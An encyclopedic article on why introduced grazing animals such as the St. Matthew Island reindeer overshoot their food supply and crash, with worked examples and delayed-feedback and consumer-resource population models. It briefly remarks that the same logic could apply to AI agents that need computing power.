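# Overshoot and resource depletion as a cause of population crashes in introduced species, and whether AI agents could crash the same way

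## What it means for a population to overshoot its food supply

In ecology, overshoot is the growth of a population above the number that its food supply can support indefinitely. It can happen when animals eat food that has accumulated over past years as well as what grows back each year. They can then keep multiplying for years after they have passed the number that the yearly growth could feed. Once the accumulated food is gone, there are many more animals than the yearly growth can keep alive, and most of them starve, leave or fail to breed. Ecologists know the pattern best from reindeer and other grazing animals that people released on islands. The same reasoning applies in principle to anything that multiplies while drawing on a limited supply, including AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own and need computing power for every copy that runs.

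### Stock, regrowth and carrying capacity

An introduced population is one that people have brought to a place where the species did not live before. Ecologists call it an invader when it spreads on its own. The stock is the food that has accumulated by the time the animals arrive, and the regrowth is the food that grows back each year. *Testing the Irruptive Paradigm of Large-Herbivore Dynamics* (Forsyth and Caley, 2006) calls the stock "capital". The comparison holds up well because the animals can eat more than the regrowth for as long as the stock lasts, just as a household can spend more than its income for as long as its savings last.

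Hardin and Baden (1977), in *Ethical Implications of Carrying Capacity*, defined carrying capacity as the largest number of a species that a habitat can support indefinitely without degrading or losing capacity for the future. For a grazing animal, this is the number that can live on the food that grows back each year. If each animal needs one unit of food a year and twenty units grow back, the carrying capacity is twenty, whether the stock holds a hundred units or a million. Many ecologists use the term more loosely. *The flexible application of carrying capacity in ecology*, a review of ecosystem studies published since the 1950s, found a wide range of definitions, most often the number that an environment "can support". That phrase doesn't specify for how long, and an island that feeds thousands of reindeer for one summer may be able to feed only a few dozen for a century.

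Lichens can build up a large stock of food but regrow very slowly. They are partnerships of a fungus and an alga or bacterium, and most reindeer depend on them in winter. In *Vegetation Recovery Patterns Following Overgrazing by Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (1987), the biologist David Klein compared lichen on two neighboring islands in the Bering Sea. In 1985 he found about 431 grams of living lichen per square meter on Hall Island, a small island with no history of grazing. He found 35 grams on St. Matthew Island, where reindeer had stripped the lichen before nearly all of them died 22 years earlier. After more than two decades with almost no grazing, St. Matthew had about 8% as much lichen per square meter as Hall Island.

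Managers removed the last reindeer from Hagemeister Island, in southwestern Alaska, in 1993. Walsh and Goward (2021), in *Monitoring recovery of overgrazed lichen communities on Hagemeister Island, southwestern Alaska*, measured 504 kilograms of lichen per hectare in 2003 and 795 in 2015, a gain of about 24 kilograms a year. Comparable ungrazed land carries between 5,070 and 6,658 kilograms per hectare, so the yearly regrowth was less than half of 1% of a full stock. A healthier mat would probably have regrown faster, since new lichen grows from living lichen and this mat had little left. Two measurements are also too few to establish the shape of the recovery, and the three growth curves that Walsh and Goward tried gave recovery times from 71 to 400 years. Even if recovery took only 71 years, a herd feeding on such a mat would mostly be eating lichen accumulated in earlier years. Forsyth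 and Caley suggest that for reindeer feeding almost entirely on lichen, the carrying capacity may effectively be zero, however large the herd becomes at its peak.

### Why newcomers are at special risk

A herd that has lived in one place for centuries has already eaten the plants that accumulated before it arrived, and it lives on regrowth. A newly introduced herd can still eat that accumulated supply. Klein and Shulski (2011), in *The Role of Lichens, Reindeer, and Climate in Ecosystem Change*, attribute the rapid growth of one introduced island herd to lichen that had built up while no large grazing animal lived there. They argue that lichen on such islands cannot grow as fast as reindeer deplete it, especially where the animals have no natural predators and cannot move away. Trampling in summer slows the recovery further. The officials who chose the site in 1911 had judged the conditions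 optimal because the lichen was thick, the range was empty and there were no predators.

The untouched food stock matters more here than the fact that people brought the animals. When wild reindeer on Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic, regained access to lichen-rich ground that had been without reindeer for nearly a century, they too increased rapidly and depleted the lichen.

People can also create the conditions for overshoot by building a fence. By 1989, Saudi Arabia had enclosed the Mahazat Alsayd reserve, 2,244 square kilometers of desert plain, to keep out livestock and poachers, and the vegetation recovered. Arabian oryx released there grew to a herd of hundreds within a decade. Forage then ran short in a drought, the fence stopped the animals from traveling to wherever rain had fallen, and a large part of the herd died, according to Aljohani, Bonsall and Montgomery (2026), in *The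 Implications of Ungulate Population Dynamics for Conservation and Recovery Efforts*. In open desert, some of those oryx might have found food and survived.

### A worked example

Suppose an island starts with 1,000 units of food, the most it can hold, and up to 20 units grow back each year. Each animal eats 1 unit a year. People release 10 animals in year 0, and the herd grows by 30% a year as long as there is food. Each year, the herd eats before the food grows back. The last column repeats the calculation with only the starting stock and the maximum raised to 2,000 units.

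| Start of year | Animals | Food left, stock of 1,000 | Share of the 1,000 | Food left, stock of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 100% | 2,000 |
| 3 | 22 | 1,000 | 100% | 2,000 |
| 6 | 48 | 972 | 97% | 1,972 |
| 8 | 82 | 901 | 90% | 1,901 |
| 10 | 138 | 754 | 75% | 1,754 |
| 11 | 179 | 636 | 64% | 1,636 |
| 12 | 233 | 477 | 48% | 1,477 |
| 13 | 303 | 264 (runs out this year) | 26% | 1,264 |
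| 14 | 394 (larger stock only) | – | – | 981 |
| 15 | 512 (larger stock only) | – | – | 607 |
| 16 | 665 (larger stock only) | – | – | 115 (runs out this year) |

The herd passes the island's carrying capacity of 20 animals in year 3, but there is no visible sign of this because the food stock is still full. At the start of year 11, the herd is nine times the carrying capacity, yet 64% of the food remains, enough to feed that many animals for three and a half years. But the herd keeps growing, and in years 11, 12 and 13 it eats about 696 units, more than the 564 it ate in the previous eleven years. In year 13, the 303 animals find 284 units, including regrowth, and most of them survive. The next year they find only 20 units. If the herd shrinks to the number that regrowth can feed, it loses 93% of its members.

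Doubling the food stock makes it last about three years longer. A herd growing at 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years, so it needs little longer than that to eat the extra food, and it peaks at 665 animals instead of 303. If regrowth doubles to 40 units while the stock stays at 1,000, the stock lasts only one year longer and the herd peaks at 394. Unlike a larger stock, faster regrowth also doubles the number of animals that can live on afterwards, from 20 to 40.

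Among other things, the arithmetic ignores that animals eat worse and breed less as food runs short, which would lower the peak, and that lichen grows back more slowly once little of it is left, which would deepen the fall. The growth rate is realistic, though. The Alaska Game Commission's *Caribou Management studies* (1958) put the average growth of the St. Matthew Island herd at 34% a year. It also described the animals sampled there in the summer of 1957 as in excellent condition, less than seven years before nearly all of the herd died.

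Abundant food and healthy animals don't show that a population is safe, because they reflect only how much food is left at the moment. The danger depends on how far yearly consumption exceeds yearly regrowth. An inspector visiting the imaginary island in year 11 would have to measure both consumption and regrowth to detect it.

### The brake that hunger applies

In the worked example, nothing slows the herd's growth until the food is gone. Real populations usually show some density dependence, meaning that their birth or death rates depend on how many individuals share the resource. As each animal's share shrinks, fewer young survive, then females breed less, and finally adults die.

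Aljohani and colleagues looked for this slowing of growth in yearly counts of Arabian oryx and sand gazelle, using four populations of each from reserves in Jordan, Oman and Saudi Arabia. Growth slowed as numbers rose in both species. In their preferred model, each doubling of an oryx herd went with a drop of about 0.17 in the ratio of one year's count to the previous year's. Some of that drop may come from management rather than hunger, because people at several reserves released more animals in the early years, which inflated growth while herds were small. The oryx counts also suggest that conditions one and two years earlier still affected growth.

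Such delays let a fast-growing herd exceed its limit, because a check on growth that responds to last year's crowding takes effect too late. *Long-Term Trends in Possum Numbers at Pararaki* (Thomas, Hickling and colleagues, 1993) describes overshoot as the result of time lags in the adjustment between grazing animals and their food. The paper is about possums, Australian marsupials that settlers released in New Zealand.

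Not every enclosed herd overshoots its food supply, however. Louw, Parrini and Marshal (2024), in *Density Dependence in Large Herbivores Inhabiting an Insular Nature Reserve*, followed five grazing species for two decades in a fenced South African reserve of 130 square kilometers, where nobody had hunted or removed animals since their introduction in the 1980s. Zebra, wildebeest and blesbok numbers followed an S-shaped curve, and most of the populations settled near a steady level, although the statistical evidence that growth slowed as density rose was clear in only some of them. Rainfall there varies little from year to year. The food is mostly grass, which regrows much of its bulk every season, so a growing herd has far less food built up from earlier years to live on.

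### Crash or slow decline

Ecologists call the whole sequence of rapid increase, peak and steep fall an irruption. There is less agreement on how steep the fall must be to count as a crash. Gunn, Miller and Barry (2003), in *Conservation of erupting ungulate populations on islands*, define a crash as the loss of at least 30% of a population within one year, though they admit the threshold is arbitrary. A herd that lost 29% a year for three years would shrink by almost two-thirds without meeting the definition. Still, the threshold helps separate sudden crashes from slower declines, which people tend to confuse. In 1970 the ecologist Graeme Caughley published the classic description of an irruption, based on Himalayan tahr, a kind of wild goat, in New Zealand. Their numbers fell over nearly a decade, and Caughley did not use the word crash. Gunn and colleagues think that readers got the idea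 that a crash is inevitable from a few memorable graphs of other herds.

The New Zealand possums also declined slowly. Trapping records show a fall of about 80% between 1945 and 1965, an average of less than 8% a year. Thomas and colleagues report possums foraging by daylight, feeding on deer carcasses and lying dead in their nests, so hunger was plainly involved. Exhausted food can therefore reduce a population gradually over many years, and when a herd dies off in a single winter, something else may also have sped up the decline.

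### Three rival explanations

A mass die-off has three possible explanations: the animals exhausted their food, bad weather killed them, or bad weather struck a herd that was already short of food. Starvation alone does not show which is correct, because animals starve in all three cases. Even when food is plentiful, ice can keep them from reaching it.

Weather alone can cause a population to crash. On Bathurst Island in the Canadian High Arctic, caribou fell from about 3,000 in the summer of 1994 to fewer than 100 in the summer of 1997, through three of the most severe winters on record. Snowfall was close to twice the average, and thick ice covered the plants. Crowding does not explain the decline. Gunn and colleagues point out that the herd had produced plenty of calves in the summers before, that plant surveys found no sign of depletion, and that muskoxen, which use the land quite differently,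 died in the same years. They also cite an Australian drought that killed about 40% of kangaroos, mostly within three months. The death rate in an area was unrelated to how many kangaroos lived there.

A population that exhausts its food leaves different evidence: a stripped range, falling body weights and few surviving young in the years before the die-off, and deaths even in an ordinary winter. The evidence was mixed when the possums' numbers dropped abruptly again in 1977. Adults had been losing weight for years as their preferred trees disappeared, and Thomas and colleagues suspect that severe weather then made the weakened population crash.

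*Climate, snow, ice, crashes, and declines in populations of reindeer and caribou* (2010) supports the combined explanation more generally. It covers 31 declines in 12 populations, with losses between 25% and 99%, and attributes all of them to crowding interacting with weather. It also notes that few data exist on whether hard snow or ice covered the range in those winters. Almost any die-off will fit the combined explanation if nobody recorded either the food or the weather. To make the explanation testable, one has to ask whether a smaller herd would have survived the same winter, and whether the same herd would have survived a mild one.

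Those questions are hard to answer after the fact. About 300 reindeer starved on Hagemeister Island in the winter of 1991–92, when snow was exceptionally heavy and the best lichen was almost gone. Gunn and colleagues doubt that crowding killed them, because calves continued to survive well and most of the dead were adult bulls, which can enter winter exhausted from the mating season. Walsh and Goward emphasize the damage to the lichen and believe that removing the herd spared the island the worse damage seen on St. Matthew. Managers shot 750 of the remaining reindeer in November 1992 and moved another 120 elsewhere, so it is unknown what would have happened to the herd otherwise.

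## Population models in which delay or stored food leads to a crash

Whether a smaller herd would have survived the same winter depends on how births and deaths change with herd size, which ecologists describe with equations. The simplest equation for growth on a limited supply cannot produce a crash. To produce one, a model needs either a delayed limit on growth or a food stock that the animals eat down.

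### Growth that stops at the limit

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed the logistic equation in the 1830s:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of animals, K is the carrying capacity, and r is the yearly growth rate of a population with plenty of food. The left side is the number of animals added per year. The term in brackets slows growth as the population rises, falling from close to 1 when the population is small to 0 when N reaches K.

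Suppose the logistic equation has a carrying capacity K of 1,000 and a growth rate r of 0.28, which means growth of about 32% a year while food is plentiful. A population of 500 then grows at a rate of 70 animals a year, falling to 25 a year at 900 and fewer than 3 at 990. Growth is zero at 1,000, so the population can't rise past that size. Lasting cycles are also impossible, because the population would have to grow at a given size on the way up and shrink at the same size on the way down, and the equation gives only one growth rate for each size.

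This behavior depends on the standard models' assumption that a population adjusts instantly to changes in its surroundings, including changes it causes itself. Wangersky and Cunningham singled out this assumption early on in *Time Lag in Population Models*.

Calculating in yearly steps builds in a short delay, because the herd's size at the start of the year sets its growth for the whole year. Forsyth and Caley note that a yearly version of the logistic can produce an irruption only when the growth rate r is above 2, which would multiply a herd more than sevenfold in a year. They estimated rates of about 0.06 to 0.42 for seven populations of sheep, deer, ibex and reindeer. Krebs, in *Population dynamics of large and small mammals*, puts all large plant-eating mammals below 0.45. A one-year delay is therefore far too short to make a herd of grazing animals overshoot.

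### A brake that acts late

The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson introduced a longer delay in 1948. Ruan (2006), in *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics*, explains the reasoning with water fleas. The size of a water flea's clutch depends on the food available while the eggs were forming, and by the time they hatch, many other young may have joined the population. Hutchinson therefore made the brake depend on the population a fixed time T earlier:

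dN/dt = rN(t) × (1 − N(t − T)/K)

This is the delayed logistic. When the population first reaches K, the brake still reflects the smaller population of T years ago, so growth continues. Growth stops T years later, when the brake reflects a population of K. By then the population is above K, and it starts to fall. It keeps falling for T years after it drops back below K, because the brake still reflects the earlier crowding.

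The product rT determines how serious this is. Close to the carrying capacity, the equation reduces to a statement about the gap n between the population and K:

dn/dt = −r × n(t − T)

If the gap closes steadily, it has the form n = e^(−st), with s positive. Substituting this gives s × e^(−sT) = r. The left side is at most 1/(eT), so the gap can close steadily only if rT is at most 1/e, about 0.368. If the gap swings with constant size, it has the form n = cos(wt). As rT increases, this first becomes a solution when rT equals π/2, about 1.571, and w equals r. One full swing then takes 2π/r years, four times the delay.

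The table applies these thresholds to a population with r = 0.28. The last three rows come from solving the full equation numerically.

| rT | Delay if r = 0.28 | Behavior | Peak divided by trough | Length of cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.368 | up to 1.3 years | smooth approach to K | – | – |
| 0.368 to 1.571 | 1.3 to 5.6 years | overshoot, then shrinking swings | – | – |
| 1.6 | 5.7 years | lasting cycles | 2.56 | 23 years |
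| 2.1 | 7.5 years | lasting cycles | 42.3 | 34 years |
| 2.5 | 8.9 years | lasting cycles | 2,930 | 48 years |

Just past the second threshold, the peak population is less than three times the lowest. Lengthening the delay from 5.7 to 8.9 years raises that ratio more than a thousandfold. In the last row, a herd that peaked at 2,930 animals would fall to one. In the equation, the population always recovers because N can become tiny without reaching zero, but a real herd reduced to one animal would die out.

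The calculation with n holds only near the carrying capacity, and it took decades to prove that the thresholds apply more widely. In 1955 E. M. Wright proved that every population in the equation settles at K if rT is below 1.5, and conjectured that the same holds up to π/2. *A proof of Wright's conjecture* (2017) confirmed this, which was still an open problem when Ruan surveyed the field. *A proof of Jones' conjecture* (2018) showed that when rT is above π/2, the equation has exactly one cycle in which the population crosses K at intervals longer than the delay.

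A long delay doesn't always destabilize a population. Ruan also considers a model in which both present and past numbers slow growth. If present numbers slow it at least as strongly as past numbers do, the population settles however long the delay is. A herd whose calves die as soon as food runs short has some of this protection, even if its adults' breeding responds late.

The effect of a delay also depends on where it appears in the equation, and in some models a long delay causes extinction without a boom and crash. *Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology* (2019) describes an alternative delayed logistic equation that cannot sustain cycles, but in which a long enough delay drives the population extinct. Models of slow maturation can give a similar result when they count the young that die before they mature, which Wolkowicz (2025) notes is rarely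 done in *Adding a fecundity-survival trade-off to a discrete population model with maturation delay*. In models that do count these deaths, a longer delay lowers the population's steady level, and a long enough delay drives it extinct.

For reindeer, the delay from breeding alone is fairly short. *Application of a delayed logistic equation to a reindeer population*, by Watt, Jovanoski and colleagues, puts it at about 25 months, with seven months of pregnancy and eighteen for a female to mature. In Hutchinson's equation, a delay this short can cause only limited overshoot. Because the population never grows faster than r, it must already have been fairly large T years before it reached K, so its growth has already slowed by the time it gets there. Adding up the remaining growth shows that the peak cannot exceed K multiplied by e^(rT − 1 + e^(−rT)). With r at 0.28 per year and a delay of 25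 months, the overshoot is at most about 15%.

A crash, meaning a 30% loss within a year, would need a much longer delay. At the same growth rate, the earlier population that limits current growth would have to average 2.27 times the carrying capacity over that year. In the equation, the population can't get that high unless the delay is at least 5.8 years, nearly three times the delay estimated for breeding.

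If delayed feedback causes crashes in reindeer, most of the delay must come from something other than pregnancy and growing up. The obvious source is the food stock, which can sustain a herd through years of overgrazing. But as *Relationships between the delayed chemostat and the delayed logistic equation* (2015) points out, Hutchinson did not model the resource explicitly. The delay in his equation, T, stands in for everything that happens to the food.

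### A stock that only shrinks

The simplest way to include stored food is to let the limit itself fall as animals eat. Watt and colleagues start from a model that Huzimura and Matsuyama published in 1999:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/C)

dC/dt = −bN

C is the number of animals that the remaining food can temporarily support. Watt and colleagues call it the carrying capacity, although without regrowth the true carrying capacity is zero from the start. Each animal reduces C by b per year, so at b = 0.1, ten animals reduce it by one a year.

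The herd grows until N equals C, then shrinks as C keeps falling. If b is smaller than r, the number of animals per remaining place levels off at r/(r − b), and the herd then declines at a constant yearly rate of rb/(r − b). If b is larger than r, the food and the herd both reach zero in a finite time.

Watt and colleagues fitted the model to counts of reindeer on St. George Island, in the Bering Sea, and got r = 0.469 and b = 0.0842. Those values imply that the herd would eventually shrink by about 10% a year. For the same herd to shrink by 30% a year, each animal would have to destroy about 0.2 places a year, more than twice the fitted amount. So a population can decline slowly even when it completely exhausts food that never grows back, if each animal uses up only a small part of the supply.

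Adding a delay of 2.06 years to the growth term reduced the total squared error of the fit by 58%. The fitted peak rose from 156 animals to 196, against 222 in the counts, and the model reproduced some of the smaller swings during the decline. The fitted r was 0.557, which makes rT about 1.15, in the range where swings fade. The fitted delay is very close to the 25 months expected from pregnancy and maturation. This match is encouraging, but any model fits better with an extra adjustable number, and a bad winter can also cause a dip in the population.

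### Food that grows back

The stored-food model is too pessimistic for most ranges, where plants do regrow. The ecologist Graeme Caughley argued in the 1970s that a grazing population should be studied together with its plants, an approach that Krebs considers the key to herds without effective predators. It takes one equation for the vegetation and one for the animals, each depending on the other. A standard pair is the Rosenzweig–MacArthur model. Abbott and Dwyer (2007), in *Food limitation and insect outbreaks*, use it as a benchmark for plant-eating insects. With V for the vegetation and H for the herd, it reads:

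dV/dt = gV(1 − V/M) − aVH/(1 + ahV)

dH/dt = eaVH/(1 + ahV) − dH

The first term is the regrowth of vegetation, which is logistic with rate g and maximum M. Regrowth is fastest at half the maximum and very slow when little vegetation is left. The second term is grazing. Animals find food faster where it is thicker, at a rate set by a, but each bite takes time h to handle, so an animal's intake levels off as food becomes more abundant. In the herd's equation, e converts food eaten into new animals, and d is the death rate.

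The delay comes from the vegetation, because the amount of food left today depends on all the grazing of earlier years. Neither equation has a separate term for past conditions.

Abbott and Dwyer plot the model with g = 0.2, M = 150, a = 0.02, h = 1, e = 1 and d = 0.4. They had insects in mind, but if time is measured in years, a herd on full vegetation grows at a rate of 0.35 per year, which is plausible for reindeer. Suppose each unit of H stands for ten animals, and people release ten animals on ungrazed land. Solving the equations numerically gives roughly the following results.

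| Year | Animals | Food, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 5 | 57 | 95% |
| 8 | 150 | 86% |
| 10 | 280 | 72% |
| 12 | 460 | 50% |
| 13 | 540 | 35% |
| 14 | 580 | 22% |
| 15 | 540 | 12% |
| 16 | 450 | 7% |
| 18 | 250 | 3% |
| 20 | 130 | 2% |
| 25 | 25 | 3% |
| 30 | 7 | 8% |
| 36 | 3 | 21% |

In this example, the herd's steady level is about 130 animals, where births balance deaths and grazing balances regrowth. The herd passes that number between years 7 and 8, when almost 90% of the food is still there. Growth slows as food declines, unlike in the worked example with a constant 30% growth rate, but it slows too late to prevent an overshoot. The herd peaks in year 14 at more than four times its steady level.

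By year 20 the herd is back to about 130 animals, but only 2% of the food is left, so the herd keeps shrinking for another sixteen years while the plants slowly recover. At the lowest point about three animals remain, so few that an accident or a bad winter could kill them all.

The steepest yearly loss in the example is 29%, just short of a crash. Even with no food, the herd would lose only a third of its members in a year, because in the equation starving animals stop producing young but die at the same rate as well-fed ones. The model can therefore explain how a herd gets into danger, but not how quickly it dies. A near-total die-off in one winter requires a death rate that rises sharply once body reserves are gone, or weather that cuts every animal off from food at the same time.

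### Why richer food can make matters worse

In the same equations, the herd can also approach a steady level smoothly or through shrinking swings, depending mainly on M, the most vegetation the land can hold. With the other values unchanged, a herd cannot persist if M is below 33. Between 33 and about 39, the approach is smooth. Between about 39 and 117, the herd overshoots and settles after a series of shrinking swings. Above 117, the swings continue indefinitely and deepen as M rises.

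Making the land richer can turn a stable herd into one that repeatedly booms and collapses. The ecologist Michael Rosenzweig described this effect, known as the paradox of enrichment, in 1971. *Moving forward in circles* (Barraquand, Louca and colleagues, 2017) treats it as one case of a broader rule that a stronger flow of energy from food to consumers tends to destabilize both.

The herd holds steady at an amount of food that depends only on the animals' own traits: how well they find food, how long they take to eat it, how many young they produce from it and how fast they die. In the example, this amount is 33 units, whatever the value of M. Richer land supports a larger steady herd, but the herd still grazes the vegetation down to 33 units, which is a smaller share of what the land could hold.

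A small disturbance can then grow. If plants become slightly more abundant, animals that are already nearly full eat only a little more, so they remove a smaller share of the plants, which become more abundant still. If plants become scarcer, the animals remove a larger share and the decline continues. Competition among the plants counteracts both changes, but only weakly when vegetation is far below its maximum. Animal populations that can hold steady on very sparse food are therefore especially prone to boom and collapse.

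The regrowth rate g does not affect whether cycles last, but slower regrowth makes a smooth approach to equilibrium less likely. The vegetation in the example can grow by up to 20% a year when sparse, but the lichen that Walsh and Goward measured on Hagemeister Island gained only about 4% a year.

Richer land has a different effect in Hutchinson's equation. Doubling the carrying capacity, K, doubles the population at every stage but doesn't change the timing or relative size of the swings. The two models' predictions match for delay but differ for extra food, so predicting the effect of extra food requires knowing whether the animals deplete its source.

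Abbott and Dwyer found that the Rosenzweig–MacArthur model exaggerates insect damage. Over a wide range of parameter values that produced outbreaks, plants in the model were below three-quarters of their maximum for 69% to 92% of the time. In field records of four groups of outbreaking insects, the averages ranged from 11% to 44% of the time. Leaves often return within a season or two. The model's prediction of long depletion is much more plausible for lichen that recovers as slowly as that on St. Matthew Island.

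### Nicholson's blowflies

In the wild it is hard to tell whether delayed feedback caused a population's swings. The Australian entomologist A. J. Nicholson tested this in the laboratory in the 1950s with sheep blowflies. *Why do populations cycle?* (Kendall, Briggs and colleagues, 1999) reports that he gave the larvae unlimited food. Adults had unlimited sugar water to keep them alive, but the protein they needed to produce eggs came in a fixed amount every two days. Conditions in the cage stayed constant, so weather could not have caused any swings.

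When adult flies were numerous, each got too little protein to lay many eggs. But the shortage did not kill them, and flies from eggs laid in better times were still emerging. Numbers fell only later, as the adults died without enough young to replace them. The few survivors then had plenty of protein and laid many eggs. Nearly all the larvae had enough food, and a large new generation of adults appeared about two weeks later.

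In the fly population that Kendall and colleagues analyzed, the number of adults ranged from 60 to 8,920 and cycled about every 40 days. Nicholson recorded the flies for nearly two years, long enough for many cycles.

Hutchinson's equation reproduces the general pattern with rT at about 2.1. But a 40-day cycle then implies a delay of about 9 days, and the flies actually took 12 to 16 days to develop. In 1980 William Gurney and colleagues replaced it with an equation that separates births from deaths:

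dN/dt = P × N(t − T) × e^(−N(t − T)/N₀) − δN(t)

N is the number of adults and T the time from egg to mature adult. P is the maximum number of eggs an adult lays per day, counting only eggs that survive to maturity, and δ is the adults' daily death rate. N₀ is the number of adults at which the whole population lays the most eggs. Ruan reports that this model gives a delay of about 15 days, much closer to the flies' real development time.

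Because of the middle term, crowding sharply reduces the number of future adults. In one of Kendall and colleagues' fits, P is 4.77, N₀ is 573 and the delay is 14 days. With those values, 573 adults produce about 1,000 future adults a day, while 5,000 adults produce only about 4.

Kendall and colleagues also used the flies to test whether they could use a model to identify the cause of a cycle. Ignoring what they knew about the feeding regime, they compared two explanations, that adults compete for food and that larvae do. Adult competition, the actual cause, matched the counts better overall. They could reject any model in which crowding acts immediately, because such models produce cycles shorter than twice the development time. Delayed feedback produces cycles of two to four times the development time, and the flies' 40-day cycle falls within that range.

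The fit was still imperfect, partly because the flies were evolving. By the end of the experiment, they reproduced better under crowding but laid fewer eggs in good conditions.

The blowfly experiments show that a delay can cause enormous population swings without bad weather or damage to the food supply. The flies had no stored food to use up, and each new ration of protein arrived in full however many flies had competed for the last one, which helps explain why the population kept recovering. Reindeer, by contrast, reduce their future food supply when they strip a lichen mat, and a model with only a simple delay leaves this out.

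### What the equations leave out

A model can reproduce a population's rise and fall without identifying the cause. Krebs notes that researchers have reproduced small-rodent cycles with models based only on food and with models based only on predators, so at least one kind must misrepresent what happens in the field. The blowfly test worked partly because Nicholson controlled the food.

None of these equations includes hard winters or other weather, which is the most serious omission for island herds. Barraquand and colleagues explain that random good and bad years can sustain population swings that would otherwise fade. They cite an analysis of Canadian snowshoe hares in which crowding and predators together did not sustain the hares' ten-year cycle until the researchers added climate. Watt and colleagues acknowledge that their own model leaves out climate, but they consider its lack of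 lichen regrowth the more serious gap.

The equations for grazing animals also treat all animals as alike. A real herd with many old animals and few calves can be about to shrink even if its total looks healthy. Age differences can soften a crash if early calf deaths slow the herd's growth, or worsen it if many animals reach old age together.

These models assume that animals cannot leave and have only one kind of food. Krebs describes how Serengeti wildebeest follow the seasonal food supply. A herd on a small island cannot migrate, so the models suit small islands better than continents. But animals can change their diet almost anywhere, as the possums at Pararaki did. A second food can delay a collapse, but it can also keep a herd large while it eats what remains of the first food.

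Births and deaths in these equations depend only on present or past conditions. The herd in the table is still growing in year 13, when it has used up almost two-thirds of its food, because nothing in the equations lets it act on a forecast. The equations would need at least one more term to describe a population that could measure its food stock and limit its own growth.

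## The reindeer of St. Matthew Island, 1944 to 1966

In August 1944 the United States Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St. Matthew Island, a treeless island of 332 square kilometers in the Bering Sea. The reindeer were meant to feed the 19 men at a radio navigation station there if supplies could not get through. According to the Geophysical Institute's *When Reindeer Paradise Turned to Purgatory*, the men left before they had shot any of them. The reindeer had thick lichen to eat, no predators and no way off the island. Their population grew to about 6,000 by 1963, then fell to 42 by 1966.

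Biologists agree about the herd's growth but disagree about what caused the crash. David Klein, who surveyed the island before and after the die-off, blamed the combination of overgrazed lichen and a severe winter. Miller, Barry and Calvert, in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* (2005), argue that the winter would have killed almost the whole herd however much lichen had been left. They call the die-off the largest single-year crash ever recorded in reindeer or caribou, which are the same species.

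### How people counted the herd

| Summer | Reindeer | Per square kilometer | Average yearly growth since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 | 0.1 | – |
| 1957 | 1,350 | 4 | 34% |
| 1963 | 6,000 | 18 | 28% |
| 1966 | 42 | 0.1 | – |

Klein and Whisenhant (1958), in *Saint Matthew Island Reindeer-Range Studies*, describe the first survey. Over four days in the summer of 1957 they covered the island on foot from southeast to northwest and counted 1,226 reindeer. Fog hid some animals at the northern end. They counted fewer bulls than they expected in a herd of that kind, so they assumed most of the missing animals were bulls, added about 10% and rounded the total to 1,350.

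*The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (Klein, 1968) reports the later surveys. In 1963, two Coast Guard helicopters surveyed the whole island, and the count was 6,000 reindeer. In 1966, Klein's party searched on foot again, found 42 reindeer and confirmed the number from the air on the day they left, so the 1966 figure is very reliable. The 1963 figure is a round number reported without a margin of error. It also comes from a different method than the 1957 figure, which affects any estimate of how fast the herd grew between those years.

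### Dating the die-off

Nobody counted the herd between the summers of 1963 and 1966. Klein tried to visit the island in 1965 but could not arrange transport. The accepted date of the crash, late in the winter of 1963–64, is inferred from evidence left on the island.

On May 18, 1964, observers flew over the snow-covered island in a Navy plane to photograph the herd, but they saw no reindeer. Klein assumed at the time that the plane had flown too fast and too high. In August 1965 a party of Coast Guard hunters searched for three days and found one group of about 40. They also reported skeletons all over the island, bleached white, with no flesh or hide left, which suggests that the animals had died more than a few months earlier. By the summer of 1966 moss was growing on the bones. The ten reindeer that Klein's party shot that year were all at least four years old, so none had been born in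 1963 or later.

The bones of four fetuses that Klein found among the skeletons narrow the date further. He estimated that the fetuses had been 38 to 48 centimeters long. Fetuses from reindeer on St. Paul Island, farther south, had measured about 22 centimeters on January 19 of the previous year and about 34 on February 15. At that rate of growth, the four mothers died between roughly February 23 and March 15. Four deaths are too few to date thousands of others, but the skeletons often lay in groups of ten or more, which suggests that whole bands died within a short time.

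Klein found no marrow fat in any of the long bones he examined. Marrow fat can last five years or more after death, and a starving animal burns it last, so these reindeer starved to death. Starvation fits either explanation.

### The case for a food shortage

In 1957 Klein marked out square-meter plots on the island's lowlands, where the lichen was thickest, and mapped their plants. He mapped the plots again in 1963 and 1985. The table, from his later study of the island's recovery, gives the percentage of ground covered by each kind of plant, averaged over eight plots.

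| Plant | 1957 | 1963 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichen | 74.4 | 12.7 | 30.5 |
| Sedge | 11.2 | 16.5 | 6.8 |
| Willow | 9.6 | 12.4 | 12.6 |
| Grass | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Moss | 0.5 | 1.1 | 35.3 |

Lichen cover fell by 83% in six years, and the loss by volume was even greater. On ungrazed Hall Island, the lichen mat was 8 to 12 centimeters deep. On St. Matthew's old winter range in 1963, it was rarely deeper than 1 centimeter, and much of it was loose, dead fragments. If lichen had once covered three-quarters of that ground to a depth of 10 centimeters, about 2% of its volume remained. Grazing caused only part of the damage. The reindeer's hooves also shattered the dry lichen, and the island's constant wind blew the pieces away.

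Sedge, grass and willow spread into the gaps, and their combined cover rose from about 21% of the plots in 1957 to 31% in 1963. The herd more than quadrupled over the same years, so the cover of these plants per reindeer fell by about two-thirds. Klein thought there was still enough summer forage in 1963, though the animals had to compete for the best of it. The plants in their stomachs were much less nutritious than samples he picked by hand. By 1966, with almost no competition left, the survivors were eating better.

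The reindeer were also smaller by 1963. By Klein's figures, adult females weighed 38% less than in 1957, and adult males 43% less. These percentages are imprecise, because the 1958 field report lists weights for only two adult cows and one adult bull. The decline itself is much more certain. Animals of every age were smaller in 1963 and had smaller skeletons, which means they had grown up on poorer food.

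Klein's last piece of evidence was a fall in the number of young per 100 cows, from 75 calves and 45 yearlings in 1957 to 60 calves and 26 yearlings in 1963. From the yearling figures, he calculated that the herd's yearly growth had slowed from about 29% to 17%. He found little sign of disease. Three of the fifteen animals examined in 1963 had lungworm, none of them badly.

Klein concluded that four factors together caused the crash: overgrazed lichen, too many reindeer competing for what was left, poor body condition at the start of winter, and deep snow.

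### Where the figure of 1,670 comes from

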